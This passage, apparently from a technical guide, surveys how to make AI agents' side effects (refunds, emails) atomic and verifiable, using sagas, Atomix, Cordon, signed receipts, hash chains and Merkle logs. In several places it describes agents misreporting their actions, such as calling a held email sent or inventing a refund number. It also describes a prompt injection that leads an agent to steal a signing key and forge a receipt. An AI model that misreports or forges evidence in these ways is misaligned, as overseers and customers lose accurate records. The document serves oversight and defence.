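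The prototype prevented every error that He and Yu injected in 28 test histories. It added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to generate a response. The assumptions are harder to meet. Trusted software must record every input the model receives, every program that writes to the protected data must respect the locks, and outside sources must honour their reservations. The guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's reasoning, so an agent that picks the wrong one of two orders from current data will still pass.

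### Announcing a change or asking first

The word "committed" can mean much less than it does in a database. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, present a protocol for agents that work for different people or organizations and share something, such as a code repository or a travel plan. A coordinator puts their changes in order and flags conflicts. Each session must choose one of two models at the start:

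- In the *post-commit* model, an agent makes the change and then announces it. If the change conflicts with another agent's work, someone may have to reverse or offset it.
- In the *pre-commit* model, an agent proposes the change and waits for the coordinator's permission. It then makes the change and declares that it has done so.

In the second model, permission alone doesn't make an operation "committed". This distinction is useful in reports because an agent with approval for a refund could easily write that the refund is done. Keeping the status at "proposed" until the agent has acted distinguishes approval from completion.

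In both models, however, the message that makes an operation "committed" comes from the agent. It includes short codes computed from the contents of the affected files before and after the change. The coordinator rejects the message if the first code is out of date, which stops one agent from silently overwriting another's work. Anyone who can read the files can check them against the second code. A refund leaves no shared file to check, so its "committed" status would depend only on the agent's message unless the shop also required a record from the payment service.

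MPAC's all-or-nothing batches have a similar limit. If one operation in a batch fails, the coordinator removes the others from its register, but this can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

MPAC depends on a single coordinator, and agents may not change anything shared while it is down. After the coordinator recovers, it compares its record with the state each agent reports. If they differ, the protocol requires an explicit decision on how to resolve the difference and never merges the two automatically. Qian and colleagues tested MPAC with live Claude agents in seven demonstrations. Their main measurement comes from a single run in which three agents reviewed code 4.8 times faster than when they worked one after another. This speedup is not evidence of whether an agent's declarations are true.

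## Holding back and undoing an agent's actions

Since neither the payment service nor the mail service can promise to commit, the shop's harness can only approximate two-phase commit. It can hold an action back until the rest of the task has succeeded, or take the action right away and undo it if a later step fails. Holding back suits an email, which nobody can recall once it is sent. A hotel booking is better made right away and cancelled if necessary, because the room may be gone if the agent waits.

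### Sagas and compensation

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) worked out the standard way to undo a task with several steps. It deals with database transactions that run for a long time and make shorter ones wait. The paper proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a *saga*. Each smaller transaction commits on its own, and other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either all of the smaller transactions complete or compensating transactions make up for the ones that completed.

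Suppose the customer with the faulty product would rather have a better model that costs 40 dollars more. The agent reserves the new item ($T_1$), charges the customer 40 dollars ($T_2$) and books a courier ($T_3$). Each step $T_i$ has a compensation $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the saga runs as

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

If no courier is available, the harness refunds the charge and then releases the item. It compensates in reverse order because later steps tend to depend on earlier ones. If it released the item first, another buyer could take it while the shop still had the customer's money.

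A compensation offsets a step but doesn't erase it. In a saga, each change becomes visible as soon as its step commits, so the customer may get a card notification for the 40-dollar charge before the refund.

Compensations can fail too, for instance because the customer has closed the card account. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, has the coordinator retry a failed compensation and alert a human operator if the failure is permanent. The retries need idempotency keys, or the shop may refund the charge twice. The guide also warns about late commits, such as a charge that goes through after it has timed out and the harness has already tried to refund it.

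The order also matters for steps that have no compensation. arc42 advises against placing an email or a payout early in a saga. Such a step should be either the *pivot*, which settles whether the task goes ahead, or a later step that the coordinator can retry until it works. In the original task, the refund is the natural pivot and the email comes after it. Reversing the refund would mean charging the customer's card again, probably without permission. If the email fails, the harness should keep trying to send it, or ask the staff to phone the customer, without reversing the refund.

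### Try-confirm-cancel

*Try-confirm-cancel* avoids some compensation by splitting each action into two steps. Each service offers a "try" operation that reserves something, a "confirm" operation that makes the reservation final, and a "cancel" operation that releases it. The coordinator calls "try" on every service. If every call succeeds, it confirms all the reservations. Otherwise, it cancels the ones that were made.

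With a card payment, the shop can authorize the 40 dollars, book the courier, and only then capture the money. If no courier is available, it cancels the authorization and the customer never pays.

The method resembles two-phase commit, but a reservation, like the hotel hold, may expire before the coordinator confirms it. Each service also needs a suitable "try" operation, though the harness can imitate one for email by storing the message and sending it on "confirm".

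### How Atomix decides when to commit

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine holding back and undoing in one system for agents. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that declares which resources a call touches and what kind of effect it has. Atomix then handles the call according to its class:

| Class | Examples | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
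|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database write, refundable booking | Runs the call | Accepts the effect as final | Runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Write to a local file | Stores the change | Applies it | Discards it |
| Irreversible | Email, money transfer | Holds the call back | Runs the call | Discards it |

In Mohammadi and colleagues' main example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and then emails a confirmation. The reservations are reversible, though the hotel charges a cancellation fee. Atomix makes them immediately, and the agent gets real confirmations from the providers. Atomix holds the email back and sends the agent its own reply saying that the email is queued. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

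It is harder to decide when to commit, because several agents may be working on the same records. Atomix goes through five steps:

1. While the agent works, the adapters record every resource it reads or changes. Each call gets an *epoch*, a number that fixes its place in the order of work.
2. Once no call is still running, the orchestrator (the part of the harness that schedules the work) *seals* the transaction. Any later read or effect aborts it, so the list of resources can't grow after this point.
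3. Atomix waits until all earlier work on those resources has finished.
4. It checks whether another transaction has changed anything the agent read. If so, it aborts the transaction and retries it on the new data.
5. It runs an extra check if the developer has supplied one, and then commits and releases the held effects.

The third step uses a number called a *frontier* for each resource $r$. The orchestrator may raise $\text{frontier}(r)$ to $e$ only after every transaction that touches $r$ and has an epoch below $e$ has committed or aborted. Let $\mathcal{R}(T)$ be the resources on the list of a sealed transaction $T$, and let $e(T)$ be its latest epoch. Then $T$ may commit only if

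$$\text{frontier}(r) \geq e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}(T).$$

In plain words, a transaction has to wait until nothing earlier can still change what it read or what it is about to change.

Suppose two employees ask two agents to refund the same order. The first agent's transaction has epoch 7 and the second's has epoch 9. Both agents have read that the order has no refund yet. The second transaction can't commit until the order's frontier reaches 9, which requires the first to finish. When the first commits its refund, the second agent's information is out of date, so Atomix aborts the second transaction and retries it with the refund now visible to the agent. Transactions on other orders don't have to wait, because each order has its own frontier.

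In the shop's task, Atomix would probably hold back both the refund and the email, since it treats money transfers as irreversible. On commit, it would release the refund, then the email. If the mail service permanently rejected the email, Atomix would stop after a limited number of retries and record a "partial commit", noting which effect went out and which failed. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no software above the tools can prevent a partial commit, because only the services could offer two-phase commit or try-confirm-cancel.

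### What the Atomix tests found

Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and injected faults into 30% of tool calls. A task counted as clean only if the agent succeeded and left no duplicates or unwanted effects. With Atomix, the agent finished 17 of the 30 tasks cleanly. With checkpoint replay, which restarts the agent from a saved state after a failure, it finished 16. With six other approaches, including sagas and try-confirm-cancel, it finished between 0 and 7% of tasks cleanly.

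The gap between Atomix and sagas is less impressive than it looks. The researchers implemented the rival approaches themselves, and the results depend heavily on how the faults occur. When faults hit 10% of calls independently, the agent finished 22 tasks with Atomix and 8 with no transactions at all. When faults came in bursts of three and hit about 12% of calls, it finished 20 and 18. The model also limited the results, because the agent finished only 6 of 10 tasks with Atomix even when there were no faults.

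Another test checked whether emails went out when they shouldn't. In 500 trials, something made the transaction abort, such as a timeout or a failed tool:

| Approach | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel, written for this email tool | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |

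Every approach delivered all 500 valid emails. The zero for Atomix follows almost directly from its design, since it sends emails only on commit and an aborted transaction never commits. Try-confirm-cancel did equally well but took about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter, so the main advantage of Atomix here is less work for the developer.

The guarantee assumes that every call with a side effect passes through an adapter (the complete mediation condition), that adapters describe and classify effects correctly, and that the orchestrator never raises a frontier early. If an adapter lists too many resources, transactions only wait longer. But when adapters listed too few, Mohammadi and colleagues counted 66 violations in 200 trials, and the 300 emails in the table show the effect of a wrong classification. Atomix enforces whatever the adapter declares, so developers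 have to find these mistakes themselves.

### Committing only what the user asked for

Atomix controls when it releases an action's effects but doesn't check whether it should. In one test it committed all 22 invalid actions, and it stopped all 22 once the researchers added a suitable check.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, build their system around a check of this kind. Cordon applies file changes to a separate copy and puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It also tracks which results influenced which later actions. Before anything takes effect, it evaluates the whole task $T$ against the user's current intent $I_t$, the agent's authority $A_t$ and the system's policy $P_t$:

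$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, (I_t, A_t, P_t)) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D).$$

Here $E$ stands for outgoing effects, which must still be in the outbox. $W$ and $D$ stand for local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo.

Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal by itself, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon can block the message because it has recorded that the message came from the summary and the summary came from the logs.

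Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Strategies modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, noticed 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But they built the workflows around five types of risk that Cordon's rules address, such as mass deletion and leaked secrets, so the result doesn't show how it would handle other risks. The checks didn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. On tau-bench, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it.

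Cordon could stop a refund on an order that the staff member never named, which an idempotency key can't do. But someone would first have to express the request in a form that a program can check. After a crash, if an email may already have gone out, Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the available information for a person to review.

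### Finding the right compensation

In their 2024 design GoEX, Patil and colleagues argued for letting agents undo actions and for confining the damage they can do. GoEX relied on tools that supported this, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out. Later systems have tried to work out the compensating actions for each task.

In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), language models plan a task as a saga. The system records which steps depend on which, so if a flight booking fails, it cancels the hotel booking too. Separate agents with short contexts check the plan. Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems, such as getting a family to Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. The tests used no live services, so they show little about whether compensations work in practice.

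They did reveal a relevant mistake by a model working alone. In one problem, a driver called Pat reached the airport at 12:40 and a traffic alert arrived at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat setting off for the airport at 1:05. An agent that loses track of completed actions in this way can't identify what it has to undo. SagaLLM guards against this with a permanent log of completed actions.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that leaves less of the recovery to the model and logs every tool call. After an error, the software retries if the problem seems temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it compensates all the logged actions in reverse order and adds a report of the rollback to the agent's context. If a compensation fails, it sends the error to the user. In the published pseudocode, the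 rollback stops there, so actions from earlier in the task stay in place.

RAC relies on pairs of tools in which one reverses the other, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". Developers can declare these pairs in the agent's settings or in a tool's Model Context Protocol description. Otherwise, a language model has to find them. If a tool has no match, RAC treats it as having no side effects. That is reasonable for a command that prints text on a screen but wrong for email, because a rollback could finish without an error while the customer still has a false confirmation. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this default is a simplification.

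In their hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while two ordinary agents failed every time. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all four failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the results suggest that a better model doesn't solve the problem.

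The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain because Perera and colleagues had to repair its code before they could run it. In a separate test without limits, the repaired version kept replanning and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. With real bookings, many of those compensations could have incurred cancellation fees.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts all four classic database guarantees (atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability) to agents. Its agent works in short cycles of exploring, acting and checking. If a cycle fails the check, the system removes it from the agent's workspace and context and tries again. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same underlying model. In one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed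 in the context.

These tasks involve only data files and code, so the results don't cover actions such as refunds or emails. Removing failed attempts from the agent's context could even be harmful when they have outside effects. If the agent charged a customer during a failed attempt, it couldn't mention the charge later because it would no longer see it. Sun and colleagues keep a separate record of each run, and the agent's report would have to draw on that record.

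### A held email reported as sent

Holding an email back protects the customer from a false confirmation, but it also gives the agent a new way to make a false report. In the Atomix booking example, the agent sees the reply "queued" while the email is still inside the harness. A mail provider that replies "queued" already has the message, whereas the harness may still discard it. If the agent writes "I've emailed you the confirmation" and the flight booking then fails, the email never goes out.

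The harness can reduce this risk by returning "held, not sent" to the agent and requesting the final report only after the transaction has committed or aborted. Atomix reports the outcome to the agent. A customer in a live chat may not want to wait, but the agent can write "I'll email you once the booking is complete".

Holding an action back also withholds its result. If the harness holds the refund, there is no refund number yet, and an agent writing the email might make one up. The agent could instead leave a placeholder for the harness to fill in after the payment service replies.

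Read-backs can also lead to duplicate emails. An agent that looks in the Sent folder won't find a held email, so it may call the email tool again, as the agents in Li's experiments did after a timeout. The harness would then hold two emails, and if they had different keys, it would send both on commit. To avoid this, the harness should include held messages when it answers a read-back.

### An undone charge is still a charge

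After a successful compensation, an agent may report that nothing happened. In the example with the better model, the shop charged the customer $40 and then refunded it because no courier was available. It would be false to tell the customer, "The order didn't go through and you weren't charged." The customer's card statement may show both the charge and the refund, and the refund may take days to arrive. The agent could truthfully say, "I charged you $40, but no courier was available. I've requested a refund, which is still pending."

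The final balance is the same whether the shop never charged the customer or charged and refunded the same amount. The harness can't use it to identify the false version, so the balance fails Zhu and Chang's test for sufficient evidence. The harness needs the individual ledger entries for the charge and the refund.

Ordinary code can also report an undo that didn't fully work. Atomix labels each aborted transaction, for example as "clean" if the compensations succeeded or "unresolved" if one failed. Mohammadi and colleagues made some compensations fail on purpose and compared the labels with what had happened. All 600 transactions had the right label when the labelling was switched on, but Atomix wrongly reported 36 of 600 as clean when it was switched off.

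Even a correct "clean" label means only that the compensations succeeded. It would apply to the customer who paid 40 dollars and got it back, so a report based on the label alone would leave out both the charge and the refund.

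## Signed receipts and who signs them

The ledger entries for a charge and its refund prove what happened only if nobody could have altered or omitted any of them. A signed receipt makes alteration detectable, and a log of linked receipts can expose some omissions. How much either proves depends mostly on what the signer could see.

### A receipt for the refund

Suppose the harness writes a receipt when the payment service answers the 40-dollar refund request. The fields below combine the designs in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* and Maxwell's *Epistemic Guard* (2026), an open-source tool that records agents' calls:

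| Field | Value for the refund | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | A unique number | Distinguishes this call from an identical one |
| Tool | "refund" | Names the operation |
| Input hash | Hash of the order number and amount | Fixes what the agent requested |
| Output hash | Hash of the payment service's reply | Fixes what came back |
| Time | 10:04:50 on 5 December 2026 | Dates the call by the signer's clock |
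| Executed | Yes | Shows that the service didn't reject the call before running it |
| Succeeded | Yes | Shows that the reply did not report an error |
| Signature | A code computed from the other fields | Exposes later changes |

These designs compute each hash, or short code, with a public function, SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different result. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) gives the example of the word hello, whose hash begins with 2cf24dba without quotation marks and 5aa762ae with them. The signer and the checker therefore have to agree on exactly which bytes to hash.

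Hashing keeps the customer's details out of the receipt, but nobody can read "pending" from a hash, so the harness must store the full reply as well. Hashing also doesn't hide values that are easy to guess. Someone who knows the order number could hash every amount from one cent to 100 dollars, which takes only 10,000 attempts, to find the match. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes an optional remedy, adding random data to each field before hashing it. The shop can later reveal the amount and its random data to an auditor without revealing the customer's name.

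If the payment service rejects a request because the amount is missing, Maxwell's tool records "no" for both "executed" and "succeeded". If the service runs the refund and returns an error, the tool records "yes" for "executed" and "no" for "succeeded". It records the same values if the service crashes halfway through the call, although the refund may have gone through. A "no" for "succeeded" therefore means that no successful reply arrived, and only a separate error code distinguishes a refusal from an unknown outcome. The tool also records "yes" for "succeeded" when the reply is "pending", because that reply contains no error, so a "yes" doesn't confirm that the refund went through.

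### Why a checker can forge an HMAC

A hash alone doesn't protect the receipt, because anyone who changes the amount can compute a new hash. The signer has to add a secret. *Tool Receipts* uses an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret key. For a key $k$ and a message $m$,

$$\text{HMAC}(k, m) = H\big((k \oplus a) \,\|\, H((k \oplus b) \,\|\, m)\big).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins two pieces of data, and $k \oplus a$ and $k \oplus b$ combine the key (padded to a set length) with two fixed constants. To check a receipt, the harness recomputes the code with the same key and compares the two codes.

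Anyone who can make this check can also forge a receipt, since computing the code for a false message $m'$ takes the same steps. This is harmless while the harness checks its own records, because the model doesn't have the key. But if the shop gives the key to an auditor, either of them could have written any of the receipts, so the codes can't settle a dispute between them.

In a public-key signature scheme, the signer keeps a private key that produces signatures and publishes a matching public key that can only check them. An auditor with the public key can therefore check every receipt but can't forge one. Maxwell uses Ed25519, a common scheme with 32-byte keys and 64-byte signatures.

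The auditor must not take the public key from the receipt. A forger could sign a false receipt with a new private key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature would pass. Farley calls this "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance.

A signature protects only the fields it covers. In the structure in *Tool Receipts*, the HMAC covers the identifier, the tool, the two hashes and the time, but not the number of results. Someone could change "3 results" to "0 results" without invalidating the HMAC. The full output would reveal the change, if the harness had kept that output.

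### Deleting a receipt from a chain

Valid signatures on individual receipts don't show whether one is missing. To detect gaps, the signer can include in each receipt the hash of the one before it. Suppose the shop's agent makes three calls:

1. $R_1$ records the 40-dollar refund.
2. $R_2$ records the confirmation email and contains $H(R_1)$.
3. $R_3$ records a second 40-dollar refund, made by mistake, and contains $H(R_2)$.

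If someone deletes $R_2$, a checker computes $H(R_1)$ and finds a different hash in $R_3$. Changing the hash in $R_3$ to match would invalidate its signature. Only someone with the private key could repair the chain, by signing a new version of $R_3$.

If someone instead deletes $R_3$, which records the mistaken refund, the checker finds nothing wrong. Both remaining signatures are valid, $R_2$ still contains $H(R_1)$, and neither receipt shows that a third existed. Farley considers this the omission most worth guarding against, because the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would prefer to hide.

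The signer can fix this by sending an outside party a signed statement of the number of receipts so far and the hash of the last one. If someone deletes $R_3$, a checker who gets the statement "three receipts, ending in $H(R_3)$" from that party will notice that only two are left. A copy stored next to the receipts doesn't help, since whoever deletes $R_3$ can delete the copy too. Receipts written after the latest statement remain unprotected, so the shop should send statements often.

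Zhu and Chang's method for experiments avoids this problem by having the researcher sign a list of all runs in advance. A shop can't do the same because it doesn't know beforehand how many calls the agent will make.

Receipts must also be added to a chain one at a time. If two agents add receipts at the same moment, both receipts may contain the same previous hash, and the chain splits. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) recommends a separate log for each signer. Maxwell's tool locks the file so that writers take turns, and the chain stayed intact when four threads added a total of 100 receipts.

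### Merkle logs and outside witnesses

Checking one old receipt against the last hash of a chain means recomputing every link after it. A *Merkle tree* makes this much faster. The log hashes each receipt, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. For four receipts,

$$L_i = H(0 \,\|\, R_i), \quad N_{12} = H(1 \,\|\, L_1 \,\|\, L_2), \quad N_{34} = H(1 \,\|\, L_3 \,\|\, L_4),$$

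$$\text{root} = H(1 \,\|\, N_{12} \,\|\, N_{34}).$$

To prove that $R_2$ is in the log, the operator supplies $L_1$ and $N_{34}$. The auditor computes $L_2$ from the receipt, then $N_{12}$, then the root, and compares that root with the one the operator signed. The operator has to supply two hashes for a log of four receipts and about 20 for a log of a million. The 0 and 1 at the start of the hash inputs prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a receipt.

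Certificate Transparency uses such logs for the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser. A company that issues certificates might mistakenly give an impostor one for somebody else's site. The site's owner can search the public logs for certificates they never requested. The log's operator can also prove that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. An outsider who kept yesterday's root can therefore detect if the operator drops an old entry.

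A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing one to the shop's customers and the other to its auditor. Each log would pass every check on its own, so the customers and the auditor would discover the difference only by comparing the roots they had received.

The IETF has published SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a general architecture for logs of signed statements. An issuer signs a statement and registers it with a *transparency service*, which returns proof of the registration. SCITT also calls this proof a "receipt", but it isn't a record of a tool call. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies SCITT to agents, with the company that runs the agent as the issuer and an independent custodian as the transparency service. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes registration to protect against shortened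 chains and conflicting versions.

A transparency service can show that the shop stated on a certain date that it had paid a refund, but it would also have to check with the payment company to show that the statement is true.

### What each signer can prove

| Signer | What its signature can prove | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | The model wrote this tool call or report | The provider |
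| The harness | The harness sent this request and got this reply | The shop, or an agent that can read the key |
| A proxy outside the agent's process | This request and reply passed through the proxy | Whoever runs the proxy or controls its key |
| The payment service | The service stated that the refund exists | The payment service |
| An independent witness | The record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since | The witness, if it colludes with the shop |

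The provider handles only the text going into and out of the model. Its signature could show whether the model asked for 40 dollars or 400, but not whether the harness carried out the request. The exception is a tool that the provider runs itself, such as Anthropic's web search, because the provider then also acts as the harness.

The harness is well placed to support call claims because it sends the requests and receives the replies. But Dembowski (2026), in *AgentLedger PoB*, objects that a log written by the process under audit isn't independent evidence, because the same software produces the actions and the record. An auditor would have to trust the shop, and the shop would have to be sure its agent can't read the signing key. If the agent can run programs on the same machine, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page might lead it to find the key and sign a receipt for a refund that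 never happened.

Maxwell therefore puts the key in a *proxy*, a separate program between the harness and a Model Context Protocol server. The proxy starts the server, removes the key from the settings that the server inherits, passes messages in both directions and signs a receipt for each call. Maxwell tested it with 40 calls, ten each of normal replies, tool errors, rejected requests and crashes. The proxy classified every call as designed, and the key never leaked into the server's settings. The shop must still run the proxy under a separate user account or in a container, or the agent may be able to read the key file. The current version connects directly only to servers on the same machine, so the shop would need extra software to reach a payment company's remote server.

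A proxy can prove only what it received over the network. If a server reports success without doing anything, the result is what Maxwell calls "a validly signed false receipt". A proxy would sign such a receipt each time OpenAI's placeholder email tool reported sending an email, because the tool doesn't send any.

Only the payment service can vouch for its own ledger. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts signed by the receiver of a request, which here would be the payment service. Neither the shop nor its agent could forge such a receipt. The service could still sign a false one, because of a software bug or to hide payments it failed to make, but the signature would let the shop prove later what the service stated. This requires a public-key signature, because with an HMAC the shop would have the same key and could have written the receipt itself.

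An independent witness makes backdating and deletion harder, although it can't see the ledger either. The time in a receipt comes from the signer's own clock, which the signer can change. Farley describes a working prototype that submits receipts to Rekor, a public log run by the Linux Foundation's Sigstore project, to prove they existed by a certain time.

Two signatures can be better than one, depending on what each signer checked. A party that signs whatever it receives only adds its name to the record. *agent-toolprint*, an open-source receipt format, has both the agent and the tool sign. Its documentation claims that this proves to any third party that the call happened as described, but the agent and the tool could agree on a false receipt. xkumakichi also allows a second signature, from the party that delegated the task, but warns that it doesn't rule out collusion or show that the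 second signer observed the result.

The keys must also belong to different parties. Farley tells checkers not to count a second signature as independent evidence unless they know that someone other than the first signer controls the second key. Otherwise the shop could create another key and confirm its own receipts.

For the refund, the most useful combination is probably a receipt from the payment service showing that the refund went through, a receipt from a proxy recording the call, and a copy of the latest log hash held by an outsider. The payment service's receipt is the hardest to get, because the shop can't produce it.

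### Proving that nothing else happened

None of these receipts alone supports an absence claim such as "I made no other charges". A chain can show that nobody has altered the recorded actions, but, as Sahu notes, an action the signer never recorded leaves no trace in it.

Let $A$ be the set of charges the agent made, $L$ the set that the log recorded, and $V$ the set that the auditor received. The auditor can infer that there were no other charges only if

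$$A \subseteq L \quad \text{and} \quad L \subseteq V.$$

The first condition is complete mediation, meaning that no charge may bypass the log. The second is that nobody has removed a receipt, which is why the auditor needs the outside copy of the last hash. If both hold, every charge the agent made is in $V$, and the auditor can count them.

Complete mediation is easy to break by accident. Maxwell says it holds only if the agent has no way around the proxy, such as direct access to a command line or a built-in tool for web requests. An agent with a command line could find the payment service's password in a settings file and request a refund directly, and the log would not record it. The shop can prevent this by storing the password only in the proxy, so the payment service refuses any request sent another way.

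*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers more routes by observing them separately. A proxy records tool calls, a trap in the command line records commands, and a third program watches for changes to files. After the session, a separate program compares these records with the agent's account and scores the account for accuracy. This should catch many omissions, but if the agent writes and runs a script, the trap records the command that started the script and not the payment requests the script then sends.

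For charges, the payment service can provide a signed list from its ledger, which is better than a complete log of the agent's actions. The ledger contains every charge on the shop's account, whichever route the request took. A signed list of all charges between 10:00 and 11:00 would therefore support the claim "there were no other charges on this account in that hour" without any proxy. The list wouldn't cover a charge through a different payment company, so the report should name the account and the period.

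If the agent reports that an order had no earlier refund, a receipt can prove that the agent searched for a certain order number and got no results. A refund may still exist if the agent entered the wrong number or searched only the past month.

A harness that writes a receipt only after the reply arrives will have no record of a refund if it crashes while waiting. Dembowski's protocol requires a record of the policy decision before the action runs. If the harness saves that record first and adds the result later, a missing result means the outcome is unknown. Toraman's August version has a section titled "Absence is not a negative claim", and by that principle a missing record of success isn't evidence that the refund failed.

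### Four proposed formats

Several developers have proposed common formats for receipts as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the IETF. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. The four compared here are individual drafts, which no IETF working group has adopted. None is a standard, and each could change or disappear.

| Draft | Latest version found | What it records | What it leaves out |
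|---|---|---|---|
| Acta (Farley) | -03, August 2026 | The tool, the decision to allow or refuse the call, the time and optionally a hash of the policy | Whether an allowed call ran or succeeded |
| Agent action receipts (Sahu) | -00, August 2026 | The action, its details, success or failure, the time and the previous receipt's hash | A dedicated field for the output |
| XAIP (xkumakichi) | -03, July 2026 | The agent, the caller, the tool, input and output hashes, success or failure, the duration and the time | A link to the previous receipt |
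| AER-1 (Zambo) | -26, cited by Maxwell in November 2026 | Whether the call ran, its arguments, identifiers, and input and output hashes | Order and signatures, which Maxwell's tool stores in its own log |

The datatracker, the IETF's online register of drafts, lists xkumakichi's draft as "I-D Exists", which means only that someone has submitted it. No IETF area director is responsible for the draft, and it expires on 3 January 2027. Farley posted version -02 of Acta in June 2026, and version -03 followed in August.

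Acta is the easiest to misread in a refund dispute. An Acta receipt marked "allow" means the shop's policy permitted the refund, and Farley warns checkers not to treat it as evidence that the refund tool ran. The draft says a second receipt should record the execution, but none of the six types it defines is a general receipt for a finished tool call, though developers can add their own. The format is better suited to showing that an agent had permission to act than to showing that it acted.

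Sahu's main contribution is to link receipts by including in each one a hash of the previous receipt's exact bytes, including its signature and any extra fields. Acta's optional chain also covers the signature, but it converts the receipt to a standard layout before hashing it. Two programs can check Sahu's links without producing identical layouts, though they still need to agree on the layout of the signed fields.

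In Sahu's format, a receipt's signature doesn't cover its extra fields, but the hash in the next receipt does. If the shop added the refund number as an extra field, someone could change it undetected before the next receipt was created. A developer can avoid this by putting the refund number in the action's details, which the signature covers.

XAIP records both hashes and gives a reason for any failure, so it comes closer to what a refund report needs. But it defines success as meeting "the agent's success criterion", so an agent that treats "pending" as success can produce a correctly signed receipt that reports a pending refund as successful. XAIP also requires the agent to sign, so the shop would have to keep the key in the harness, where the model can't use it. XAIP receipts aren't chained, so anyone can delete one unnoticed unless the shop adds its own log.

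AER-1 distinguishes a call that ran from one that succeeded. Maxwell's tool handled all 58 of the draft's official test receipts as expected, accepting 22 and rejecting 36. It also produced 50 receipts that passed the draft's checking program. These tests show that two developers can implement the format compatibly, but not whether a receipt matches what a real service did.

AER-1 receipts in a chained log would probably suit the shop best, with Acta receipts if it also needs to prove who was allowed to do what. The shop should store the original replies whichever format it picks, because a later format may hash the data differently.

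### Proofs that a model ran correctly

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Applied to a language model, it can show that a particular model produced a particular output. The provider first publishes a commitment $C$, a short code that fixes the model's weights $w$ without revealing them. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and the random numbers $r$ used to choose each word, the proof then shows that

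$$\exists\, w:\quad C = \text{Commit}(w) \ \text{ and } \ y = f_w(x, r),$$

where $f_w$ is the computation that the model performs.

Such a proof would catch a provider that charges for a large model and secretly runs a cheaper one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, lists lying about which model is running as one way a company that deploys AI might cheat. Generating the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so the shop would need a good reason to pay for one.

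A proof that the model produced a given output from a given input wouldn't tell the shop whether the customer got a refund. Suppose the model receives the reply "pending" and writes "I've refunded the $40". If the model did produce that sentence from that input, the proof is valid even if the customer never gets the money, so it fails Zhu and Chang's test for evidence of the effect.

Attestation is evidence that a system is the one it claims to be and is in a trustworthy state. Morrow makes the related point that this evidence doesn't show that the system did what it claims to have done.

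Receipts and zero-knowledge proofs can work together. If the payment service signed its "pending" reply, a proof could cover both the signature and the model's computation, showing that the model received a genuine reply before writing its report. The shop would still have to compare the report with the reply to learn that the refund wasn't complete.

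## Checking what the agent says against the receipts

Even perfect receipts won't reveal a false report until someone compares them with what the agent wrote. If a shop's staff had to do this for every refund, they would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. Several systems automate the comparison, but a program can't easily match a report written in prose to structured records.

### From a sentence to a receipt

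Suppose the agent writes, "I've refunded the $40 and emailed the customer to confirm." A checking program would work roughly like this:

1. It splits the report into clauses and picks out those that claim a completed action. "I've refunded the $40" is one, but "I'll refund the $40" and "I couldn't refund the $40" are not.
2. It identifies the action and target of each claim, such as a 40-dollar refund on a particular order.
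3. It searches this task's receipts for one with the same action and target, a valid signature and a successful result.
4. If every claim has a match, it passes the report. Otherwise it blocks the report, or returns it to the model and asks for a rewrite.

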